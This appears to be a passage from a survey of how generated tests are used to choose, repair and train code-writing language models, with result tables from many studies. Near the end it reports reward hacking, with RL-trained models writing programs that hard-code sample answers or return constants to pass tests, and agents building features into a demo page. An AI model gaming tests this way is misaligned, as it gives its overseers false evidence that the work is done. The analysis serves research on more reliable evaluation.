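The method assumes that the model samples its programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely make the same mistake. One HumanEval task is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Thirty programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, and they passed 226 generated tests, compared with 218 for the correct programs. CodeT still chose correctly because 61 programs were correct.

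It chose wrongly on a task that asks for a list to be sorted in ascending or descending order, depending on the sum of its first and last values. Four incorrect programs used the sum of the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. The incorrect group won by 552 to 474 because each group's score was its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they passed.

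With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, CodeT raised the HumanEval score from 47.0% for a program picked at random to 65.8%. Grouping the programs by their outputs on the same inputs, as AlphaCode did, gave 55.1%, so the expected outputs were useful even though some were wrong. On CodeContests, the score rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

With a weaker model, CodeT failed to pick a correct program on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had written one. The researchers blamed about 20% of these cases on vague descriptions, missed edge cases or missing import statements, and the rest on the model's failure to understand the problem.

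### Inputs on which two programs differ

Most generated tests do not help a system choose between two particular programs, because both pass or both fail. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S**, have the model look for inputs that separate them. Their system, also called S*, works in two stages:

1. The model writes 16 programs and repairs each one for up to two rounds, stopping when it passes the public tests.
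2. The system runs the programs on generated inputs and groups those with the same outputs. For each pair of groups, it takes one program from each, and the model writes inputs on which the two should differ. The system runs both programs, shows the model the outputs and asks which program is better. It returns a program from the group that wins the most comparisons.

On the list −3, −1, −2, the faulty max_element program, which starts its search at 0, returns 0, while a correct one that starts from the first element returns −1. The model only has to recognize which of these two numbers is the largest in the list, without finding the fault in the code or working out an answer from scratch.

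The table shows scores on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. Majority vote picks a program from the largest group among 16 unrepaired programs, and repair revises a single program against the public tests.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Repair | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

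S* had the best score for each model, but it combines 16 attempts with repair, while each of the other methods uses only one of these. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the special inputs contributed. Li and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

### More tests for choosing a program

*CodeT* reports how the score of code-davinci-002 on HumanEval changed with the number of generated tests.

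| Maximum tests per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 47.0% |
| 10 | 56.5% |
| 50 | 63.9% |
| 250 | 65.2% |
| 500 | 65.8% |

Ten tests gave half of the total gain, and going from 50 to 500 added less than two points.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, studied the simpler rule of picking the program that passes the most tests. They had one model write 200 programs for each HumanEval+ problem and another write up to 100 unit tests, each with one or more inputs and expected outputs. With GPT-4o writing the tests, using more of them improved the score by 11% for Llama 3 8B and 5% for Llama 3 70B. The gains were larger on harder problems. Using more tests also made up for some differences in their quality. Tests by Gemma 2 27B were much less useful than those by Llama 3.1 70B with one test per problem, but about as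 useful with 100.

More tests help because errors in individual tests can cancel out. Suppose a right program passes 85% of the generated tests and a wrong one passes 70%. If all the results are independent and the system breaks ties at random, it picks the right program 57.5% of the time with one test, about 79% with ten and 99.5% with 100. But if the model has misread the problem and this reverses the two pass rates, the system picks the wrong program 99.5% of the time with 100 tests.

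In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues also trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. They trained it on tests that accepted a correct solution and rejected wrong programs from a weaker model.

| How the system chose a program | Llama 3 8B, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o mini, HumanEval+ | Llama 3 8B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.6% | 83.0% | 12.0% |
| CodeT | 65.3% | 85.3% | 12.6% |
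| Most tests passed, tests by Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% |
| Most tests passed, tests by CodeRM-8B | 72.0% | 86.4% | 15.2% |

The gains were large for a weak model on short exercises and much smaller elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, the best method solved about five more of the 168 problems than random choice did. This gain was small partly because no selection method can help when all the programs are wrong. In one setting, sampling more programs eventually lowered the score, probably because a larger collection contains more wrong programs that happen to pass faulty tests.

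### Wrong expected outputs

Models write valid test inputs more reliably than they work out the expected outputs. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, asked four models for ten tests per problem. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right, but only 59.1% of problems had no wrong outputs. That figure would have been about 34% if the mistakes had been independent, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain problems. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem, the share of problems with no wrong outputs fell to 48.2%.

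One wrong expected output can matter more in repair than in voting, because a repair loop changes the code whenever a test fails. In one example, the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, counting positions from 0. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but its own test for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 gave the expected output as 1 instead of 4. GPT-4o then changed the program to return the first such position. The new program is wrong but still passes both public examples in the task.

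A preprint of the same study compares code repair using a model's own tests with repair using correct tests. The table gives HumanEval+ scores after two rounds of repair in which the model saw the details of each failure.

| Model | First draft | Repaired with correct tests | Repaired with its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
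| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

The models could fix their code when the tests were right. Using their own tests made all four do worse, much as five model-written tests had lowered CodeSIM's score.

The effect depends on difficulty. The next table divides GPT-4o's first drafts by whether they were correct and whether they passed all of GPT-4o's own tests.

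| Problems | Right, passed | Right, failed | Wrong, failed | Wrong, passed | Share of failing drafts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.3% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 32.7% | 56.6% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 5.1% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 2.3% | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.0% | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6% | 6% |

Most of the drafts sent for repair were already right on the easier problems but wrong on the medium ones. Telling GPT-4o only that its program had failed raised its score on the medium problems from 33.1% to 40.0%. Giving it the details of each failure, including any wrong expected output, raised the score only to 38.3%.

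Passing these tests is also much weaker evidence that code is correct when the problem is hard. Among drafts that passed GPT-4o's tests, about 4% were wrong on HumanEval and 31% were wrong on medium LiveCodeBench problems. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, few drafts passed, and all of those were wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected outputs and the verdict. They ran the program on a generated input and showed the model the values of the program's variables after each step. After two rounds, GPT-4o's HumanEval+ score rose from 87.8% to 88.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 89.0% to 87.2%. This avoided most of the damage but did not produce gains like those from correct tests.

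Newer systems try to catch wrong tests before using them. *DuET* (2026) predicts a test's expected output in two ways, by running generated code and by having a model trace pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), and combines the results by weighted vote. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's agreement between programs and tests to discard doubtful tests. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model can change either the code or the test after a failure. When all the tests pass, a prompt suggests adding more, but the model may stop if it is confident in the code. These steps can correct a mistake in a single test, but they are less likely to help if the model has misunderstood the task, because the programs and tests will then agree on the wrong answer.

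### Shared blind spots

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, warn that wrong code and wrong tests can confirm each other. For instance, in the HumanEval task about even digits, a model that treats "even digits" as even numbers could write a program that returns 10, 12, 14 and a test that expects the same list. The program would pass because the test contains the same mistake.

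A blind spot can also be a kind of input that neither the code nor the tests handle. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) examined what generated tests leave out. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 14,320 test files for 895 complex Java functions from real projects. Among the files that ran successfully, the researchers counted how often the tests tried each unusual value that a function's inputs allowed.

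| Kind of input | Share of applicable cases tested |
|---|---|
| True or false values | more than 93% |
| Empty text or lists | 38.8% |
| Null (no value at all) | 34.8% |
| Negative numbers | 23.8% |

The tests also rarely checked how a function handles errors. When the researchers deleted the code inside an error handler, the tests detected the change only about 10% of the time. Tests for simpler functions had similar gaps. A model that fails to handle negative numbers when it writes max_element may also leave them out of the tests. But people wrote the functions in this experiment, so it does not measure how often a model's code and tests miss the same cases.

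The study also found 623 test files with wrong expected outputs. These were 15.6% of the 3,991 files that failed or were unusable, and 4.4% of all the files. The models could see the function while writing its tests, and the researchers treated the function as correct. The 4.4% is not comparable with the error rates that Chen and colleagues measured on HumanEval, because writing tests from only a description is harder.

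### Agreement without expected outputs

A system can avoid wrong expected outputs by generating only inputs and comparing what the candidate programs return. Liu, Xue and colleagues keep only the inputs from generated tests and combine the programs' agreement with a score for code quality. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) produces the inputs by fuzzing, which means changing inputs automatically and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Its selection step needs neither existing tests nor further calls to a language model.

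*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) also uses agreement between programs to decide whether to answer. The system samples many programs, runs them on generated inputs and groups those with identical outputs. The confidence score is the share of programs in the largest group, so if that group contains 60 of 100 programs, the score is 60%. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise it gives no answer.

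The method was tested on 212 LiveCodeBench problems, after problems with several correct outputs were removed, using 50 programs per problem from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. A single program was correct 35.1% of the time on average, and always choosing from the largest group raised this to 50.9%. With a threshold of about 34%, the system answered 36.8% of the problems with an error rate of 2%. With a threshold of about 57%, it answered 15.6% of the problems and made no errors.

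These results are probably too optimistic, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds on the same problems that they used to measure the errors. The error rate of zero also comes from only about 33 answers. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, that result would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

They prove that the chance of accepting a low-scoring group by luck falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model produces a certain wrong behavior 40% of the time. The chance that 60 or more of 100 programs share that behavior is less than 0.1%. But if the model produces the wrong behavior 70% of the time, the group passes about 99% of the time, and sampling more programs raises that chance. The proof shows that the system measures agreement accurately, but it doesn't show that the programs are right.

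Large groups of matching programs are sometimes wrong. On HumanEval, four wrong answers scored above the threshold, all because the model had misread the description. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarifying sentence to each task, the model produced correct programs with high confidence. On LiveCodeBench, they found 14 problems where the model had overlooked a constraint and 17 where it had chosen an unsuitable algorithm. Without those 31 problems, the system could have answered 43.1% of the rest with no errors. On another 52 problems, the programs failed because they were too slow, which comparing outputs cannot reveal.

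Using two models reduced shared errors because one model often misread the task in a way the other did not. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, just as extra tests help only if they catch different faults.

### What calibration means

The third option is to ask the model how likely its program is to be correct. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its programs are correct. For example, 80% of the programs it rates at 80% should be correct.

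Suppose a model gives 50 programs a 90% chance of being correct and another 50 a 60% chance. It is calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct. If only 35 and 20 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in both groups, but its ratings still help a user choose, because the programs it rates higher are correct more often. A model that gives every program a 75% chance may be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help a user choose between two programs.

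The share used in functional clustering separated right programs from wrong ones, but it was not calibrated. On LiveCodeBench, every group with a share above about 57% was right, so the share did not match the actual chance of being right.

Weak grading tests can also make an overconfident model look well calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 100 programs an 85% chance of being correct, but only 70 are. If half of the 30 wrong programs pass the grading tests, 85 programs pass in total, and the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A model that correctly gave each program a 70% chance would look underconfident. About half of GPT-4's wrong programs passed HumanEval's base tests, so an error of this size is realistic.

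### Wrong programs that models took for right ones

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could recognize plausible mistakes. It defined a "counterfeit" as a wrong program that a model is reasonably likely to write and that passes a weak check. For HumanEval, a program had to pass at least 10% of the extended tests.

One counterfeit is supposed to check whether any two strings in a list have the same length. It pairs the strings using Python's `zip` function, but gives `zip` the same list twice, so each string is paired with itself and the program returns True for every non-empty list. Running the program on one of the two examples in the description, a list with strings of three different lengths, exposes the fault.

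The researchers gave models equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs and asked whether each was correct. Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their mistakes were mostly accepting counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not favor either answer. When the models had to predict a counterfeit's output, they often gave the output that a correct program would have produced.

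The models were no better at judging programs for problems they usually solved themselves, and their own counterfeits were no harder for them to judge than other models' were. So a second model is not necessarily a better judge just because it didn't write the code. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't apply to current ones.

### Reading correctness from internal activity

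A model's internal activity may contain information that its stated confidence does not. In December 2025, Ribeiro and Devanbu, in *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, looked for such information in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, and recorded the numbers that each layer computed at the end of the text. For each pair, they subtracted one program's numbers from the other's, then found the direction in which these differences varied most. They could then score a new program by its position along that direction, without running it.

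The models first had to choose among one right and three wrong programs for tasks in BigCodeBench, a benchmark that relies heavily on existing code libraries. The internal signal identified the right program 50–56% of the time, compared with at most 41% for stated confidence and 27.5% for random choice. Choosing the program that the model was most likely to write succeeded only 5–6% of the time.

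In this experiment, the right program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong ones came from other language models, so the signal may partly reflect a difference in style. Style could also explain why choosing by probability did much worse than chance, if the models assigned higher probability to code that resembled their own.

In a second experiment, each model ranked ten of its own programs, so the programs no longer differed in origin. The table shows how often the top-ranked program passed the BigCodeBench tests.

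| Model | Random choice | Signal learned from BigCodeBench pairs | Signal learned from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

The signal that worked well in the first experiment now did worse than random choice for all four models, as one would expect if it had partly learned style. A signal learned from a few artificial tasks did slightly better than random choice for three of the four. Few of the differences in the ranking experiment were statistically significant.

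In their introduction, Ribeiro and Devanbu report much larger average improvements over a single attempt, of 21.3% on HumanEval and 51.1% on BigCodeBench. These are relative gains, and they appear to be averaged over lists of one to five top-ranked programs, where a list counts as a success if any program in it is right. Choosing programs at random gained 32.5% on BigCodeBench by the same measure, which means that much of the improvement came from having several tries. For OpenCoder, the top-ranked program was right less often than a single ordinary attempt (8.4% against 11.4%).

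The study also counts any program that passes the benchmark's original tests as correct, and BigCodeBench has fewer than six tests per task. Some of the code the signal treats as correct may therefore be wrong and pass only because the tests are weak.

### Whether passing tests makes a model more confident

None of these experiments measures whether a model becomes more confident after it sees its program pass the public tests. Silva and Perera's overconfidence gap doesn't either, because it doesn't use the model's stated confidence. The claim that the model itself is overconfident is an inference from those results.

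Researchers could measure this by asking a model for the probability that its program is right, before and after showing it that the program passed the public tests. They would need strong hidden tests to find out how many programs were actually right. Some increase in confidence would be justified. In the earlier example, where 40% of the programs are right, passing raises the chance to 69% if 30% of the wrong programs also pass, but only to 53% if 60% of them do. A model whose estimate rose from 40% to 95% in both cases would be overconfident, and more so with the weaker tests.

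## Training models on test verdicts

Developers also use tests to train models. In the simplest method, a model writes solutions to many problems, and the developers keep those that pass and train a model to reproduce them. Researchers call this distillation if a stronger model (the teacher) wrote the solutions, and self-distillation if the model learns from its own.

The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs during training and each program earns a reward that depends on the tests. In a common version, the model writes a group of programs for the same problem. The training software then scores program i by comparing its reward, Rᵢ, with the rewards of the whole group:

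Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the model more likely to write programs with a positive score and less likely to write those with a negative one.

Suppose a model writes four programs for the max_element task. A and B are correct, C is the faulty program that starts its search at 0, and D returns the first element of the list. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows each program's score under three sets of tests.

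| Program | Original tests | Adding the list −3, −1, −2 with the right answer, −1 | Adding the same list with a wrong answer, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 |
| B (right) | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 |
| C (starts at 0) | +0.58 | −1 | +1.73 |
| D (first element) | −1.73 | −1 | −0.58 |

With the original tests, C is a false positive, and training reinforces the error in C as strongly as it reinforces the correct programs. With the wrong expected answer, A and B become false negatives, so training discourages both and strongly reinforces C.

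A false negative does less harm when developers keep only solutions that pass. They lose a correct example, but the model does not learn to avoid it. In reinforcement learning, a false negative discourages a correct program only if another program in the group gets a higher reward. If all four programs fail, every reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

### HardTestGen

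In *HARDTESTS*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) first built a better set of tests to find out how much test quality matters in training. They collected 47,136 contest problems from 13 sites, and their test-writing system, HardTestGen, produced tests for about 32,500 of them.

HardTestGen has GPT-4o write a validator for each problem and then produce three kinds of input:

- **Small inputs.** GPT-4o writes 10 inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
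- **Regular inputs.** GPT-4o writes a function that produces random inputs, and the system runs it 20 times. If nearly all random inputs would have the same answer, such as "Yes", GPT-4o writes a separate function for each answer, and the system runs each one 10 times.
- **Hacking inputs.** GPT-4o describes several programs that someone might write for the problem. For each one, it writes a function that tries to make the program fail, and the system runs that function 10 times.

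A problem about trees (networks that branch out from a single point) shows why random inputs are not enough. Suppose a program's running time is proportional to the number of points multiplied by the tree's depth. A random tree with 100,000 points is only a few dozen levels deep, so the program needs a few million steps. If the points form a single chain, the tree is 100,000 levels deep and the program needs about 10 billion steps, but a random generator would almost never produce that chain.

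The expected outputs come from up to eight human solutions per problem. HardTestGen accepts the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, and keeps only the inputs where they agree. For 25.4% of the problems, GPT-4o also wrote a checker because simply comparing outputs would not work.

He and colleagues measured precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall, another name for the true positive rate. They compared HardTestGen's tests with those in CodeContests and TACO, an earlier collection for which a language model wrote many of the inputs directly. They excluded official contest tests from both collections. The table gives precision and recall on 600 Codeforces problems, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

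| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 50.4% / 79.6% | 45.0% / 83.6% | 69.8% / 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.1% / 85.6% | 56.0% / 93.4% | 71.4% / 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% / 78.7% | 85.0% / 91.5% | 92.0% / 94.9% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

(The recall figures for people are recalculated, because the published averages divide the sum of four numbers by five.)

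For model-written programs, He and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.3 points in precision and 17.5 points in recall. The gain was largest on hard problems. At the highest difficulty, only 9.8% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 50% of those that passed HardTestGen's. They describe TACO as having a "false positive rate" above 90% on difficult problems, but this is a false discovery rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

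HardTestGen did less well on programs written by people, where its precision was slightly below TACO's. Shi and colleagues also found only a modest advantage on human submissions. On problems with one right output, its tests rejected 79% of wrong submissions, slightly more than the CodeContests tests but fewer than the CodeContests+ tests. One likely reason is that HardTestGen's large inputs are good at catching programs that exceed the time limit, which made up 30.0% of the models' wrong programs but only 14.9% of people's.

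Most of the gain in precision came from regular inputs. On AtCoder problems, the 7B model's precision was 55.5% with small inputs alone, 81.9% with regular inputs added, and 85.6% with all three kinds.

### Where test quality mattered in training

He et al. tried all three training methods and tested the resulting models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. For distillation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote one solution per problem, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was trained on those solutions. Qwen scored 17.0% before training, 25.2% after training on the 13,000 solutions that had passed the tests, and 32.9% after training on all 46,600 solutions, right or wrong.

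They conclude that test quality matters less for this method than the number of problems. The experiment shows that a large unfiltered set can be better than a small filtered one, but not how much test quality matters, because the sets differed greatly in size and neither run used weaker tests. The filter also probably removed many correct solutions, since about 14,600 of the problems had no generated tests.

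The self-distillation and reinforcement learning experiments used Qwen3-4B. Each self-distillation set had one solution for each of the same 4,989 problems. The two reinforcement learning runs used the same roughly 5,000 problems and the same settings, but different tests.

| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Own solutions that failed the tests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
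| Own solutions chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Own solutions that passed the tests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTestGen tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Self-distillation lowered the one-attempt score no matter which solutions the model learned from. Training on solutions that passed the tests lowered it less and raised the ten-attempt score. This suggests that filtering helps, but He and colleagues did not repeat the filtering with weaker tests.

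Only the reinforcement learning comparison isolates the effect of test quality. Better tests raised the one-attempt score by 2.5 points (fewer than three problems out of 105) and the ten-attempt score by 7.6 points (eight problems). Each set of tests had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of error, because TACO's tests both accept more wrong programs and reject more correct ones than HardTestGen's.

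### Expected outputs without a trusted solution

HardTestGen needs human solutions, which do not exist for problems that a model has just invented. Two projects used agreement between model-written solutions instead.

*rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research Asia and two Chinese universities, describes a collection of 418,000 problems. About 37,700 came from contests and had reference solutions. GPT-4o wrote the rest, basing each on a contest problem and its solution so that it tested similar skills. For each problem, GPT-4o also wrote a generator and a validator for test inputs, which ranged in size from 1 to 100,000.

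For the invented problems, the expected outputs come from mutual verification. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, writes several solutions, and the system runs them on all the inputs. If a majority of the solutions give identical outputs on every input, the system accepts those outputs and solutions. The reported accuracy of the outputs is 96.8%.

Only 24% of the 1.57 million problems that GPT-4o generated passed the rule. Some of the others had no valid solution, but the rule also removes good problems that QwQ-32B usually gets wrong, so the collection leans toward problems that QwQ-32B can already solve.

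*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule. It runs all the solutions on each input and takes the most common output as the right answer for that input. Suppose five of eight solutions agree on one input and a different five agree on another, so as few as two solutions may be in both majorities. *X-Coder* would accept both outputs, while mutual verification would reject the problem unless the same majority agreed on every input.

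X-Coder then chooses one solution for each problem. It scores the solutions on half of the tests, giving more weight to tests with larger inputs, and keeps the best one only if it also does best on the other half. Otherwise it discards the problem.

To measure the errors in voting, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions to 500 existing problems with known answers. With eight solutions per problem, 5.27% of the expected outputs were wrong. Wu and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but a test with a wrong expected output rejects correct programs as well as accepting programs that make the same mistake.

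More solutions from the same model helped little, probably because the model often repeats its mistakes. The error was 5.6% with four solutions and 4.9% with 16. In a separate experiment with four solutions per problem, taking two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from a Qwen model made the expected outputs 2.6 points more accurate than taking all four from DeepSeek-R1.

Voting may do worse on invented problems, which can be vague or impossible. People checked 150 of X-Coder's problems and found that 10% were poorly defined and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs. The 12.7% is a share of problems, so it is not directly comparable with the 5.27%, which is a share of individual outputs. About 94% of the wrong outputs were empty answers to problems that asked for a function without specifying its input and output format. Wu and colleagues added a filter to remove these cases before training.

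### More problems, more solutions or verified solutions

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on sets of different sizes to see what helped most. Increasing the number of problems from 32,000 to 200,000, with one solution each, raised its LiveCodeBench score from 43.7% to just over 60%. (The paper gives the final score as 62.7% in one place and 60.3% in another.)

They also varied the number of problems while keeping the total at 64,000 solutions, and found that new problems were more useful than more solutions to the same ones. The model did best with 64,000 problems and one solution each, worse with 16,000 problems and four each, and worst with 8,000 problems and eight each.

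A third comparison kept the number of problems at 64,000 and changed how the solutions were chosen. The model scored 47.0% after training on unchecked solutions and 53.4% after training on solutions that passed X-Coder's voting and selection. Checking solutions can therefore help a good deal in distillation from a teacher when it does not shrink the training set. This result limits what one can conclude from He and colleagues' larger unfiltered set.

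However, verification required generating 1.6 million solutions for 200,000 problems and running programs about 24 million times. Without verification, the same number of solutions could cover eight times as many problems, with one solution each. The experiments do not show which approach would produce the better model.

*rStar-Coder* also reports large gains. Training raised the LiveCodeBench scores of Qwen2.5 models from 17.4% to 57.3% at 7 billion parameters and from 23.3% to 62.5% at 14 billion. These figures combine the effects of new problems, long reasoning and verified solutions, so they do not isolate the benefit of better tests.

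### Training with CodeContests+ and CodeHacker

Two other reinforcement learning experiments compared weaker and stronger tests more directly. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same problems with either the CodeContests tests or the CodeContests+ tests. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with either the CodeContests+ tests or those tests plus CodeHacker's. The table shows one-attempt scores on LiveCodeBench. The two experiments used different LiveCodeBench problems, so only scores for the same model are comparable.

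| Model and training tests | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, CodeContests+ | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, before reinforcement learning | 91.0% | 63.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeContests+ | 94.0% | 58.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeHacker's tests added | 94.0% | 66.2% | 17.1% |

Better tests helped the 32B model at every level, but by at most 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues selected problems on which the new tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones, so the gain might be smaller on problems where the new tests work less well.

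In the CodeHacker experiment, the model solved 122 of 287 problems before reinforcement learning, 126 after training with the CodeContests+ tests, and 134 after training with CodeHacker's tests added. With the added tests, it solved eight more problems, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Shi and colleagues trained the model on Codeforces problems and graded it on AtCoder problems, so it is unlikely to have simply memorized the answers.

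In all three reinforcement learning comparisons, models trained with the stronger tests did better, by similar amounts. Together, the three results are better evidence than any one alone, because each difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

### How much noise training can tolerate

The differences may be small because reinforcement learning can tolerate many random errors. Suppose the tests misjudge programs at random, accepting 90% of correct ones and 20% of incorrect ones. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, correct programs receive 0.9 on average and incorrect ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that perfect tests would give, so the model learns more slowly, but training still favors correct programs.

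Errors in real test suites are rarely random. The original max_element tests pass program C every time the model writes it, so more training makes the model more likely to produce that program. Two suites with the same false positive rate can therefore affect training differently, depending on whether their errors are random or repeatedly reward the same mistake.

The results with CodeContests fit the idea that moderate noise does limited harm. Its tests accepted many more wrong submissions than those of CodeContests+, yet the model trained on them scored only slightly lower. X-Coder's models also improved during reinforcement learning, even though some of the expected outputs were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model rose from 60.3% to 62.9% and the 14B model from 64.2% to 67.5%. Neither experiment varied only the amount of noise, and X-Coder did not include a comparison run with corrected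 outputs, which might have produced larger gains.

X-Coder's reward may have limited the damage from wrong expected outputs. A program that runs scores 5 times the share of tests it passes. If one of 20 expected outputs is wrong, a correct program still scores 4.75, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero. All programs in a group are run on the same tests, so the correct ones lose the same amount and their scores relative to one another do not change.

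Under this reward, a wrong program that fails only one of 20 tests, an important edge case, also earns 4.75. If an expected output is wrong, a program that makes the same mistake can earn more than a correct one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors remain, and they reserve their more strongly verified problems for reinforcement learning.

### Accidental passes and code written for the tests

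Program C is a reasonable attempt at finding the largest number, and it passes only because the tests happen to miss its fault. A program that merely stores the answers to the known examples also passes, but it contains no attempt at the task. Both programs get the same test verdict, so training can reinforce either.

Wu and colleagues found that 60 of 700 programs (8.6%) from a model trained with reinforcement learning either contained stored sample answers or returned a trivial guess, such as a constant. All but one of these failed the hidden tests.

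Tests with new inputs catch both program C and stored answers. New inputs help less when the tests measure the wrong thing, as they did for the agents that built a table's features into a demonstration page instead of a library.
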